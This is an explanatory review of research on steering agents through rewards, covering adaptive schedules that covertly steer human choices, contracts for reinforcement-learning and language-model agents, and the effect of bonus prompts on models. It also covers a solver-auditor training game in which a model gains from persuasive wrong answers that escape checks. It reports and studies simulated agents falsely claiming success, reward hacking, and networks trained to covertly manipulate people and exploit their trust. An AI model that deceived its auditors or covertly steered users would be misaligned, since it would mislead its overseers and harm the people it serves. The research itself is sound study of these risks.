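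In the first 11 rounds, every second choice of the target earned a reward. After that, a reward required three choices, then four, then five, before the intervals shortened again towards the end. If a participant chose the other option, the sequence paused until they had committed to the target again. After ten choices in a row without a reward, the program switched to an easier sequence to keep participants from giving up.

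RaCaS put rewards on the non-target option only in rounds when the target also had one, or near the end of the session. A participant expecting the next reward in the pattern was unlikely to choose the other option at that moment.

The 262 people who faced RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time. The team had entered two nearly identical versions, with rates of 70.4% and 69.2%. Both beat the best fixed schedule, by 2 to 8 percentage points (95% confidence intervals), which puts that schedule's rate at roughly 65%.

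Participants found about 25 rewards on average, as many as they would have found by choosing at random or by sticking to either option throughout. The average participant therefore had almost no regret. Low regret does not prevent steering in this task, because both options are equally good in hindsight and the principal only has to influence which one the agent prefers.

But participants could have earned more by exploring. Those who chose the target between 40% and 60% of the time found 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest. RaCaS often left many of the other option's rewards for the final rounds, when people who were still willing to switch could collect them.

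### Models or intuition?

The claim by Dan and colleagues that quantitative models work best is hard to reconcile with RaCaS unless it refers to fixed schedules, where the CATIE schedule came first. Even there, the advantage over intuition may be small. The RaCaS team had also submitted fixed schedules, which placed the target's rewards early and the other option's rewards late or when people were unlikely to switch. The better of these reached about 64%, which was not significantly different from the CATIE schedule's result.

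RaCaS's lead doesn't prove that intuition is better than modelling either, because RaCaS could react to each participant, unlike a fixed schedule. In the 2019 simulations, adapting to the agent raised the result for the same model from 64% to 70%, a gain about as large as RaCaS's lead over the best fixed schedule.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from regularity. RaCaS also hid the other option's rewards, which would work on an agent that cares only about rewards. Separating the two would require comparing RaCaS with a version that hides rewards in the same way but gives them at irregular intervals. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that models based on reward alone are probably incomplete, but say they can't tell whether participants liked being able to predict the rewards, enjoyed a feeling of control, or wanted to avoid risk.

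### A principal that learns from data

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, had already built an adaptive schedule for the same task without a psychological idea or a hand-written learning rule. Their method has two stages:

1. Train a recurrent neural network to predict people's next choice. Such a network keeps an internal state that summarises the rounds so far. The data came from 484 people who had done the task under other schedules.
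2. Train a second network, the principal, by reinforcement learning on participants simulated by the first. The principal earns a point whenever the simulated participant chooses the target.

The second stage amounts to solving a steering MDP. Its state consists mainly of the first network's internal state, the round number and the number of rewards already used. During the experiment, the first network received each real participant's choices and rewards, so the principal always had a current estimate of the participant's state.

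Dezfouli and colleagues first tested the method on simulated Q-learners. The principal was given only data on their behaviour, not their learning algorithm, and got them to choose the target 73.4% of the time. With 157 human participants it achieved 70%, about the same as RaCaS, though the two methods were never tested on the same group of people. A quantitative model can therefore match RaCaS when the principal is allowed to adapt.

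The simulations had predicted 76.4% for people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the participants may have differed from those who supplied the training data. They also discuss a more general problem: the first network learns from ordinary schedules, but the principal may lead people into situations that rarely occur under such schedules, where the network's predictions are least reliable.

Simulated runs reveal several of the principal's tactics:

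- It begins with a series of rewards on the target.
- Once the agent prefers the target, it uses up the other option's rewards in rounds when the agent is unlikely to choose that option.
- It then rewards the target only now and then. This is enough to keep the agent there and saves rewards for later.
- If the agent tries the other option, it rewards the target more often for a short time.

The principal also adapted to individual habits. One simulated participant tended to return to the target after trying the other option and finding nothing, so the principal put a reward on the other option in the round right after each such attempt, when the participant had just left it.

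These tactics depend on the kind of learner. When Dezfouli and colleagues used the principal trained on human data against Q-learners, the target's share was only 55.2%. It was 58.1% when they used the principal trained on Q-learners against simulated people. This confirms Dan and Loewenstein's finding that most of the benefit disappears when the model is wrong.

### Mistakes and trust

Dezfouli and colleagues applied the method to two other tasks. In the first, participants had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and do nothing when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of 350 trials. The principal controlled only the order of the symbols. It offered no rewards and had no access to the responses. Participants made 11.7 errors on average with the principal's order, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The principal put more of the rare symbols towards the end, where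 people make more mistakes, but still spread them out. Participants would probably have become more alert if the rare symbols had all come together.

The second task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person receives 20 units and can invest some with the principal. The investment triples, and the principal decides how much of the tripled amount to return. People who get more back generally invest more in the next round, so the principal has to weigh its immediate profit against later investments.

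A principal trained to earn as much as possible returned a lot in the early rounds, then sharply reduced its repayments, and returned nothing in the last round. The free-fall contracts of Guruganesh and colleagues similarly start with generous pay and end with none. Over all ten rounds, this trained principal earned significantly more than one that returned random amounts.

Another principal, trained to make the two sides' total earnings equal, significantly reduced the gap between them. If the person invested 10 units, for example, it returned about a third of the resulting 30, which left both sides with 20. It also repaid generously early on to encourage people who invested very little to invest more, because equal earnings are impossible if the investment is too small.

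### How people's reactions change

A 2026 reanalysis, *Attractor Inversion* by George, Iyer and colleagues, examines what such schedules do to people's behaviour. It replaces the network that predicts choices with a much smaller one that has four internal units and is easier to interpret. For each kind of event, such as choosing the first option and getting nothing, one can then compute a fixed point, which is where the network's preference would settle if that event kept happening.

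In the two-option task, the schedules changed the fixed points for unrewarded choices but had no significant effect on those for rewarded choices. After repeated failures with the first option, the fixed point moved from −0.24 to 1.11. If these values are log-odds, as seems likely from the units, a 56 to 44 preference for one option became a 75 to 25 preference for the other. This fits the tactic of rewarding the target only occasionally, which works only if people tolerate many unrewarded choices.

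A second version of the abstract describes the schedules as reshaping "the entire attractor landscape". The narrower description is more convincing because reactions to rewards did not change.

George and colleagues also report that a person's fixed points before the manipulation predict how strongly the schedule affects them, with a correlation of −0.60. About 36% of people resisted the schedules, and they had almost no preference at the start. The correlation may overstate how predictable people are. If it compares the starting value with the later change, measurement error alone can make it negative, because a starting value that is too low by chance makes the later increase look larger.

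One proposed use of this method is to check whether a digital service is secretly steering its users. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's recorded behaviour and look for fixed points outside the normal range. An unusual fixed point would show that the user's behaviour had changed, but the auditor would still need to examine the rewards to find out whether someone had intended the change.

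### From one-cent rewards to real decisions

Participants in the two-option experiments received 40 cents for taking part and one cent per reward. Someone who found 28 rewards instead of 25 earned three cents more, so participants had little reason to examine the pattern carefully. The task ended after 100 choices, so these studies do not show whether a preference for the target would last for thousands of rounds or continue after the rewards stopped.

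Participants did not know that someone wanted them to prefer one option, or that both options had the same number of rewards. A participant who knew the totals were equal could have guessed, near the end, that a neglected option still had rewards left. The experiments therefore measure how well covert steering works. A principal that has to announce its rule, as in most of the earlier sections, might get quite different results.

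Individual results also varied widely around the averages. For RaCaS, Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report an effect of 1.16 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about one in eight participants chose the target no more than half the time.

The effect is still very large compared with those of ordinary nudges, which are subtle changes in how people encounter their choices. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that estimated the average effect at 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias. The two figures are not directly comparable, because RaCaS controlled everything that mattered in an artificial task, while nudges usually compete with many other influences. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think RaCaS might work less well outside the laboratory, but note that they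 chose many of its details arbitrarily and that a better-tuned version could have a larger effect.

They warn regulators that small changes to the setting in which people choose can do real harm, and that a company could appear to meet strict rules while steering its users against their interests. Hebrew University reports that the competition's organisers consider ethical frameworks essential for responsible use. CSIRO, the Australian research agency where Dezfouli worked, advises organisations to learn what such technologies can do and what risks they carry. Dezfouli and colleagues hope their method will help people detect and avoid manipulation. The two principals in their trust game differed only in the goal they were trained to pursue.

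## Incentives for AI agents

The people in these experiments already had their own ways of learning, but engineers can choose what an artificial agent learns from. Such an agent can therefore be given two kinds of incentive. A principal can pay an agent whose objective is already fixed, such as another company's software that weighs its income against its costs. A trainer can instead use rewards that are only numbers in a program to change the model itself, so that it behaves differently even after the rewards stop.

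### Contracts in an MDP with hidden actions

Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues study the first case in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In each state, the principal offers a contract like those of Guruganesh and colleagues, which pays for outcomes because the agent's action is hidden. Here the outcome also affects which state comes next. The principal weighs its payments against its gains, whereas Ben-Porat and colleagues gave theirs a fixed budget.

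Controlling an agent costs the principal more when the agent's actions are hidden. In one example, which we can describe as a choice between careful and careless work, careful work costs the agent 0.8 and succeeds 90% of the time, while careless work costs nothing and succeeds 10% of the time. If the principal could see the action, it could pay 0.8 for careful work. Since it sees only the outcome, it has to pay 1 per success, which gives the agent $0.9\times1-0.8=0.1$ for careful work and $0.1\times1=0.1$ for careless work. The model assumes that an agent with two equally good options chooses the one the principal prefers, so the agent works carefully. The expected payment is 0.9, which is 0.1 more than if the principal could see the action.

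The algorithm improves the two sides' policies in turn:

1. Start with any rule for choosing contracts, such as never paying.
2. Compute the agent's best response. The agent expects the principal to follow the rule in later states, but the response must cover every contract that the principal might offer now.
3. Compute the principal's best rule against that response.
4. Return to step 2 with the new rule, and stop when the rule no longer changes.

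If the process lasts $T$ steps, this takes at most $T+1$ iterations to reach a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which both policies are optimal from every state onwards. The first iteration finds the right contracts for the final states, which don't depend on estimates of later steps. The second uses these to find the right contracts one step earlier, and so on back to the start. If the principal can see actions and the algorithm starts from a rule of never paying, a single iteration is enough, because the cheapest payments leave the agent as well off in every state as it was without payments.

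This kind of equilibrium excludes threats that the principal would not want to carry out. Suppose the work above has two stages and a success is worth 14/9 to the principal. At equilibrium the principal earns 0.5 per stage, or 1 in total. It could earn 1.04 by threatening to pay nothing in the second stage after a failure in the first, because it could then cut the first payment from 1 to 0.9. But even a careful agent fails one time in ten, and the principal would then have to give up a profitable second stage, so the threat works only if the agent believes the principal would carry it out.

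The guarantee does not extend to processes that never end. In a second example, the principal gains 1.5 whenever the agent moves from one of two states to the other. The principal first calculates that an offer of 1.25 will persuade the agent to leave state 1. But if the offer applies on every visit, the agent has a reason to stay in state 1, where it can earn the payment again, and persuading it to leave now takes 1.65. That is more than the move is worth to the principal, so the principal withdraws the offer. The calculation then returns to its starting point and repeats forever.

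### Learning the contracts

For large or unknown MDPs, Ivanov and colleagues replace the exact computations with deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate values. A linear program finds the cheapest contract for each action the principal might want. They then test the contracts on agents not used in training, because a payment that is slightly too low can make an agent choose a different action.

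The first test used three randomly generated decision trees with 1,023 states each. The principal earned about 2% less than the optimum against an agent that responded perfectly. The principal aimed for the right action in only about 90% of states, but its mistakes were probably in states that the agent rarely reached or where little was at stake.

The second test was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a seven-by-seven grid for 50 steps. A coin is worth 1 to the agent of the same colour and 0.2 to the other. The agents would earn more in total if each left the other's coins alone, but agents that learn independently don't learn to do this. The principal's objective was to maximise their combined reward with as few payments as possible. It recommended an action to each agent, and the payments were intended to make following the recommendation the best choice whatever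 the other agent did, as Monderer and Tennenholtz do in games played once.

New agents that trained from scratch under these payments came close to the best possible combined reward and followed the recommendations in 80% to 90% of states. The payments totaled just over 30% of the combined reward. Paying each agent a constant proportion of that reward, with the same total spending, was much less effective because it paid too much in some states and too little in others.

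The results were worse on a smaller, three-by-three grid. The new agents found policies that earned them 5% to 10% more than obedience did, and the principal's payments worked no better than the constant proportion. Adding 10% of the combined reward to the payments fixed this. Ivanov and colleagues call such extra payments nudging, and prove that they can protect the principal against errors in its estimates of the agent's values. The method still needs access to those values during training, and the owner of a commercial agent might not want to share them.

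### Paying for a language model's answers

Companies already delegate work to agents that run on large language models. Such an agent can save money by using a cheaper model or generating fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that providers charge for), but the customer sees only the answer. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) use the linear contracts of the previous sections to work out what share $\alpha$ of the answer's value the customer should pay.

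They assume that model $m$ answers $q_m(x)=M_m(1-e^{-k_mx})$ percent of questions correctly with $x$ tokens. $M_m$ is the model's highest possible accuracy and $k_m$ is how quickly it gets there. The agent earns $\alpha q_m(x)-c_mx$, where $c_m$ is the price of a token, and so it uses

$$x_m^*=\frac{1}{k_m}\ln\frac{\alpha}{\tau_m},\qquad \tau_m=\frac{c_m}{M_mk_m}.$$

If the share is below $\tau_m$, even the first token costs the agent more than it earns. If the agent always used the same model, the customer's best share would be $\sqrt{\tau_m}$. But the agent may switch to the better model once the share reaches some threshold, and the customer may want to pay enough to reach it.

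One pairing consists of two small Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, tested on a set of mathematics problems. A token of the larger model costs four times as much. The fitted curves imply the following choice for the customer:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Best share to offer | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy | 43% | 70% |
| Accuracy points the customer keeps | 37 | 45 |

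If the agent used the larger model anyway, a share of 0.23 would be best. The customer has to pay 0.37 because the agent would otherwise use the smaller one. (These figures allow for the tokens that a model spends before it produces any correct answers, which raise the switching threshold.)

Sreenivas and Larson then let both sides learn without knowing the curves. The agent was a bandit algorithm, a program that learns from the rewards of its own choices. In each of 2,000 rounds, it received a random share and chose a model and one of 21 token budgets. They tested ten pairings, over two sets of questions, in which theory predicted a switch. The learned threshold was always within 16% of the predicted one. For the two Llama models, the learned threshold was 0.409 and the predicted one was 0.367. In four other pairings, theory predicted that one model would always be better for the agent,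 and the agent learned this too.

The customer learned next, while the trained agent stayed fixed. In each of 3,000 rounds, it chose one of 21 possible shares and saw only its own profit. It usually picked the share with the best record after adding a bonus for shares it had rarely tried. Its final choice was close to the theoretical optimum. Because the agent had stopped learning, the customer did not face the shifting or strategic responses that complicate repeated contracts. The token prices were also artificial, and Sreenivas and Larson chose most of them so that a switch would occur.

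### The incentive and its description

The bandit algorithm responds to payments because they are part of the reward it maximises, but a language model may not have such a reward. When Sreenivas and Larson asked a much stronger language model to make the agent's choices instead, it mostly chose the right model but not the right number of tokens.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes three conditions that an incentive for a long-lived personal agent must meet:

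- Contractibility: the principal can set it, and the agent can observe it before acting.
- Contingency: it depends on results that someone has verified, not on the agent's own report.
- Consumption: it changes what the agent can do or what it gains.

A contract in the model of Ivanov and colleagues meets all three conditions, but a prompt that promises a bonus nobody will pay does not. If the available actions and their payoffs stay the same, the best action does too, and the promise can work only by changing what the model believes or how it reacts to the wording.

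Su tested a model on 60 tasks with answers that a program could check, such as scheduling meetings and finding facts in documents. One version of the prompt told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. This message had no detectable effect. The model succeeded on 87% of tasks with it and 90% without it.

In another condition, most tasks went to a larger model with more room to reason, and the agent got a second try with feedback after every failed attempt. Overall success rose from 90% to 100%. The whole gain came from scheduling tasks, where success rose from 60% to 100%, because the other kinds of task were already at 100%. Cost rose 4.8-fold, so value per unit of cost fell from 6.64 to 1.62. Su presents this as evidence that allocating resources works where words do not. But a stronger model with a second try should do better whether or not it responds to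 incentives. The extra resources also did not depend on the agent's earlier performance, so the experiment does not test the full scheme.

Su tested that scheme only in simulation. Agents gained permissions and bonuses through verified work, while the system chose a model and a reasoning budget for each task. Value per unit of cost rose from 7.09 to 16.67, and the share of claimed successes that were false fell from 33% to 12%. A bonus for unverified claims left the success rate almost unchanged, at 55% instead of 54%. The simulated agents respond to incentives because Su's equations make them, so these results illustrate the theory but cannot confirm that real models behave this way. Even in the simulation, raising the bonus by half improved value per unit of cost by less than 2%.

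In other experiments, promises alone also had little effect on performance. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gave many language models tasks that economists use to measure human effort, with and without a promise of money. The average difference in accuracy was small and not statistically significant, and the same model often did better with the promise on one task and worse on another. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), a promise of money raised the motivation that Mistral 7B reported before a task from 81 to 85, but the model's performance score fell slightly, from 5.11 to 5.01.

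*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares such promises with incentives that change the task. Repeating or emphasising the model's existing goal made almost no difference in four settings. The exception was an incentive that changed the payoffs in a bargaining game by subtracting an expected penalty.

A language model's weights do not change while it answers, so even a real penalty reaches it as a text description. That description seems to matter only if it changes which action best achieves the model's task. A model seeking the best bargain has to take a penalty into account, but a model already trying to schedule a meeting correctly gains no useful information from the promise of a bonus. One could announce the same penalty to two groups of agents with memory, apply it to only one, and see whether their behaviour diverges over many rounds. This would test whether applying the penalty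 has any effect beyond that of announcing it.

### A solver and an auditor that both learn

Training works without describing the rewards to the model, because the rewards change its weights directly. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's incentive towards a behaviour as a training signal that makes that behaviour more likely. The paper applies the economics of crime and policing to two models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to check the answers.

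Suppose the solver gains 1 from a persuasive wrong answer and loses 4, compared with a good answer, if it is caught. It does better by answering well only if the auditor checks more than 25% of the time. Suppose also that the auditor gains 4 for catching a bad answer, loses 1 for a false alarm, and loses another 1 for every check. If a share $p$ of answers is good, the auditor's expected gain from a check is $4(1-p)-p-1$, which is positive only when $p$ is below 60%. In the only equilibrium, 60% of answers are good and the auditor checks 25% of answers.

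Punishing the solver more severely does not improve its answers at this equilibrium. If the penalty for getting caught rises to 8, the auditor needs to check only half as often to deter the solver, and the share of good answers stays at 60%. To raise that share to 90%, the principal has to increase the auditor's reward for a catch from 4 to 19. The models may not settle at the equilibrium, because each keeps reacting to the other. Ideally the solver would always answer well without checks, but no fixed rewards of this kind can sustain that, because the solver benefits from wrong answers again once checks stop.

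Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. Their solver writes a program or abstains, and their auditor writes a test that it expects the program to fail, or abstains. Both start as the same 7-billion-parameter coding model. Each of 80 iterations has four steps:

1. Choose one of eight reward profiles, which assign different rewards to outcomes such as a correct program, a caught bug, a missed bug and a false alarm.
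2. Train the solver under this profile while the auditor stays fixed.
3. Train the auditor under the same profile while the solver stays fixed.
4. Score the pair on separate problems, and use the score to update the estimated value of the profile.

The score represents what the principal really wants. In the simplified version of the game, a correct program is worth 1, a caught bug 0.5, an abstention 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed bug −1. The outer loop chooses profiles by Thompson sampling, which tries each profile about as often as it seems likely to be the best. Recent scores get more weight because a profile that works early in training may not work later. Like the bilevel methods that adjust incentives by feedback, the outer loop evaluates rewards by the behaviour they produce, but it needs no derivatives.

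At the start, the solver submitted a wrong program in 61.9% of cases. That rate fell to 28.6% with changing rewards, but stayed at about 60% with either of two fixed reward profiles and at 62.2% when the solver trained alone for the same total number of steps. On 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the rate was 56.8% with changing rewards and 84.0% with a simple fixed reward for correctness.

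Part of the improvement came from abstaining. On LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing rewards was right more often than the others when it attempted a task, but it solved fewer tasks overall than the solver trained with a simple fixed reward. It also scored worse on the principal's measure than that solver, the solver trained alone, and the original model. Its balance between attempting and abstaining suited the training problems but not the new ones. Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once, so they cannot tell how much of the difference was luck.

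### Rewards that exaggerate the user's preferences

Rewards can also steer a language model while it writes, without retraining it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, study a principal that chooses a reward $r$ for each possible response $y$. The steering procedure then balances reward against closeness to the original model, which ideally gives

$$\rho_r(y)\ \propto\ \rho_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

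where $\rho_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the original probability of the response and $\beta$ determines how strongly the result stays close to it. They treat this as a Stackelberg game with the principal as the leader. As with a payment, the effect lasts only as long as the principal keeps applying the reward.

In one example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The slanted answer is worth 1 to the user and the neutral one 2. With $\beta=1$, using these values as rewards raises the probability of the neutral answer to only 23%, and the user gets 1.23 on average. With rewards of 0 for the slanted answer and 3 for the neutral one, the probability rises to 69% and the user gets 1.69. The principal serves the user better by exaggerating the user's preferences, because it has to overcome the model's original bias.

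Exaggerating rewards without limit would risk reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards with poor or incoherent text. Wang and colleagues therefore limit rewards to the range from 0 to $B$. They prove that the best reward is then $B$ for every response worth more to the user than some threshold and 0 for every response worth less. The best threshold equals the average value the user ends up with.

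Suppose three responses are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the original model gives them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With $\beta=1$ and $B=1.1$, the threshold is 1.83, and the principal should reward the two better responses equally. With $B=3$, the threshold is 2.48, and the principal should reward only the best. A principal with little influence should therefore also reward the second-best response, because the best one is too rare to rely on.

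They estimated the threshold from ten sampled responses to each prompt and replaced the jump there with a smooth curve. They tested this with two existing steering methods, two models with 8 billion parameters and two collections of user requests. In all six reported comparisons, the responses scored higher on the user's original reward than responses steered with unmodified rewards or with two simpler adjustments. With one method, for example, the average score rose from 3.26 to 3.40, compared with 2.95 for the unsteered model. They left out two other combinations in which the steering method did not improve on the original model even with unmodified rewards.

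GPT-4 judged the new responses at least as good as those from unmodified rewards in 67% of comparisons. This figure counts ties as successes, so it would exceed 50% even if the two methods were equally good.
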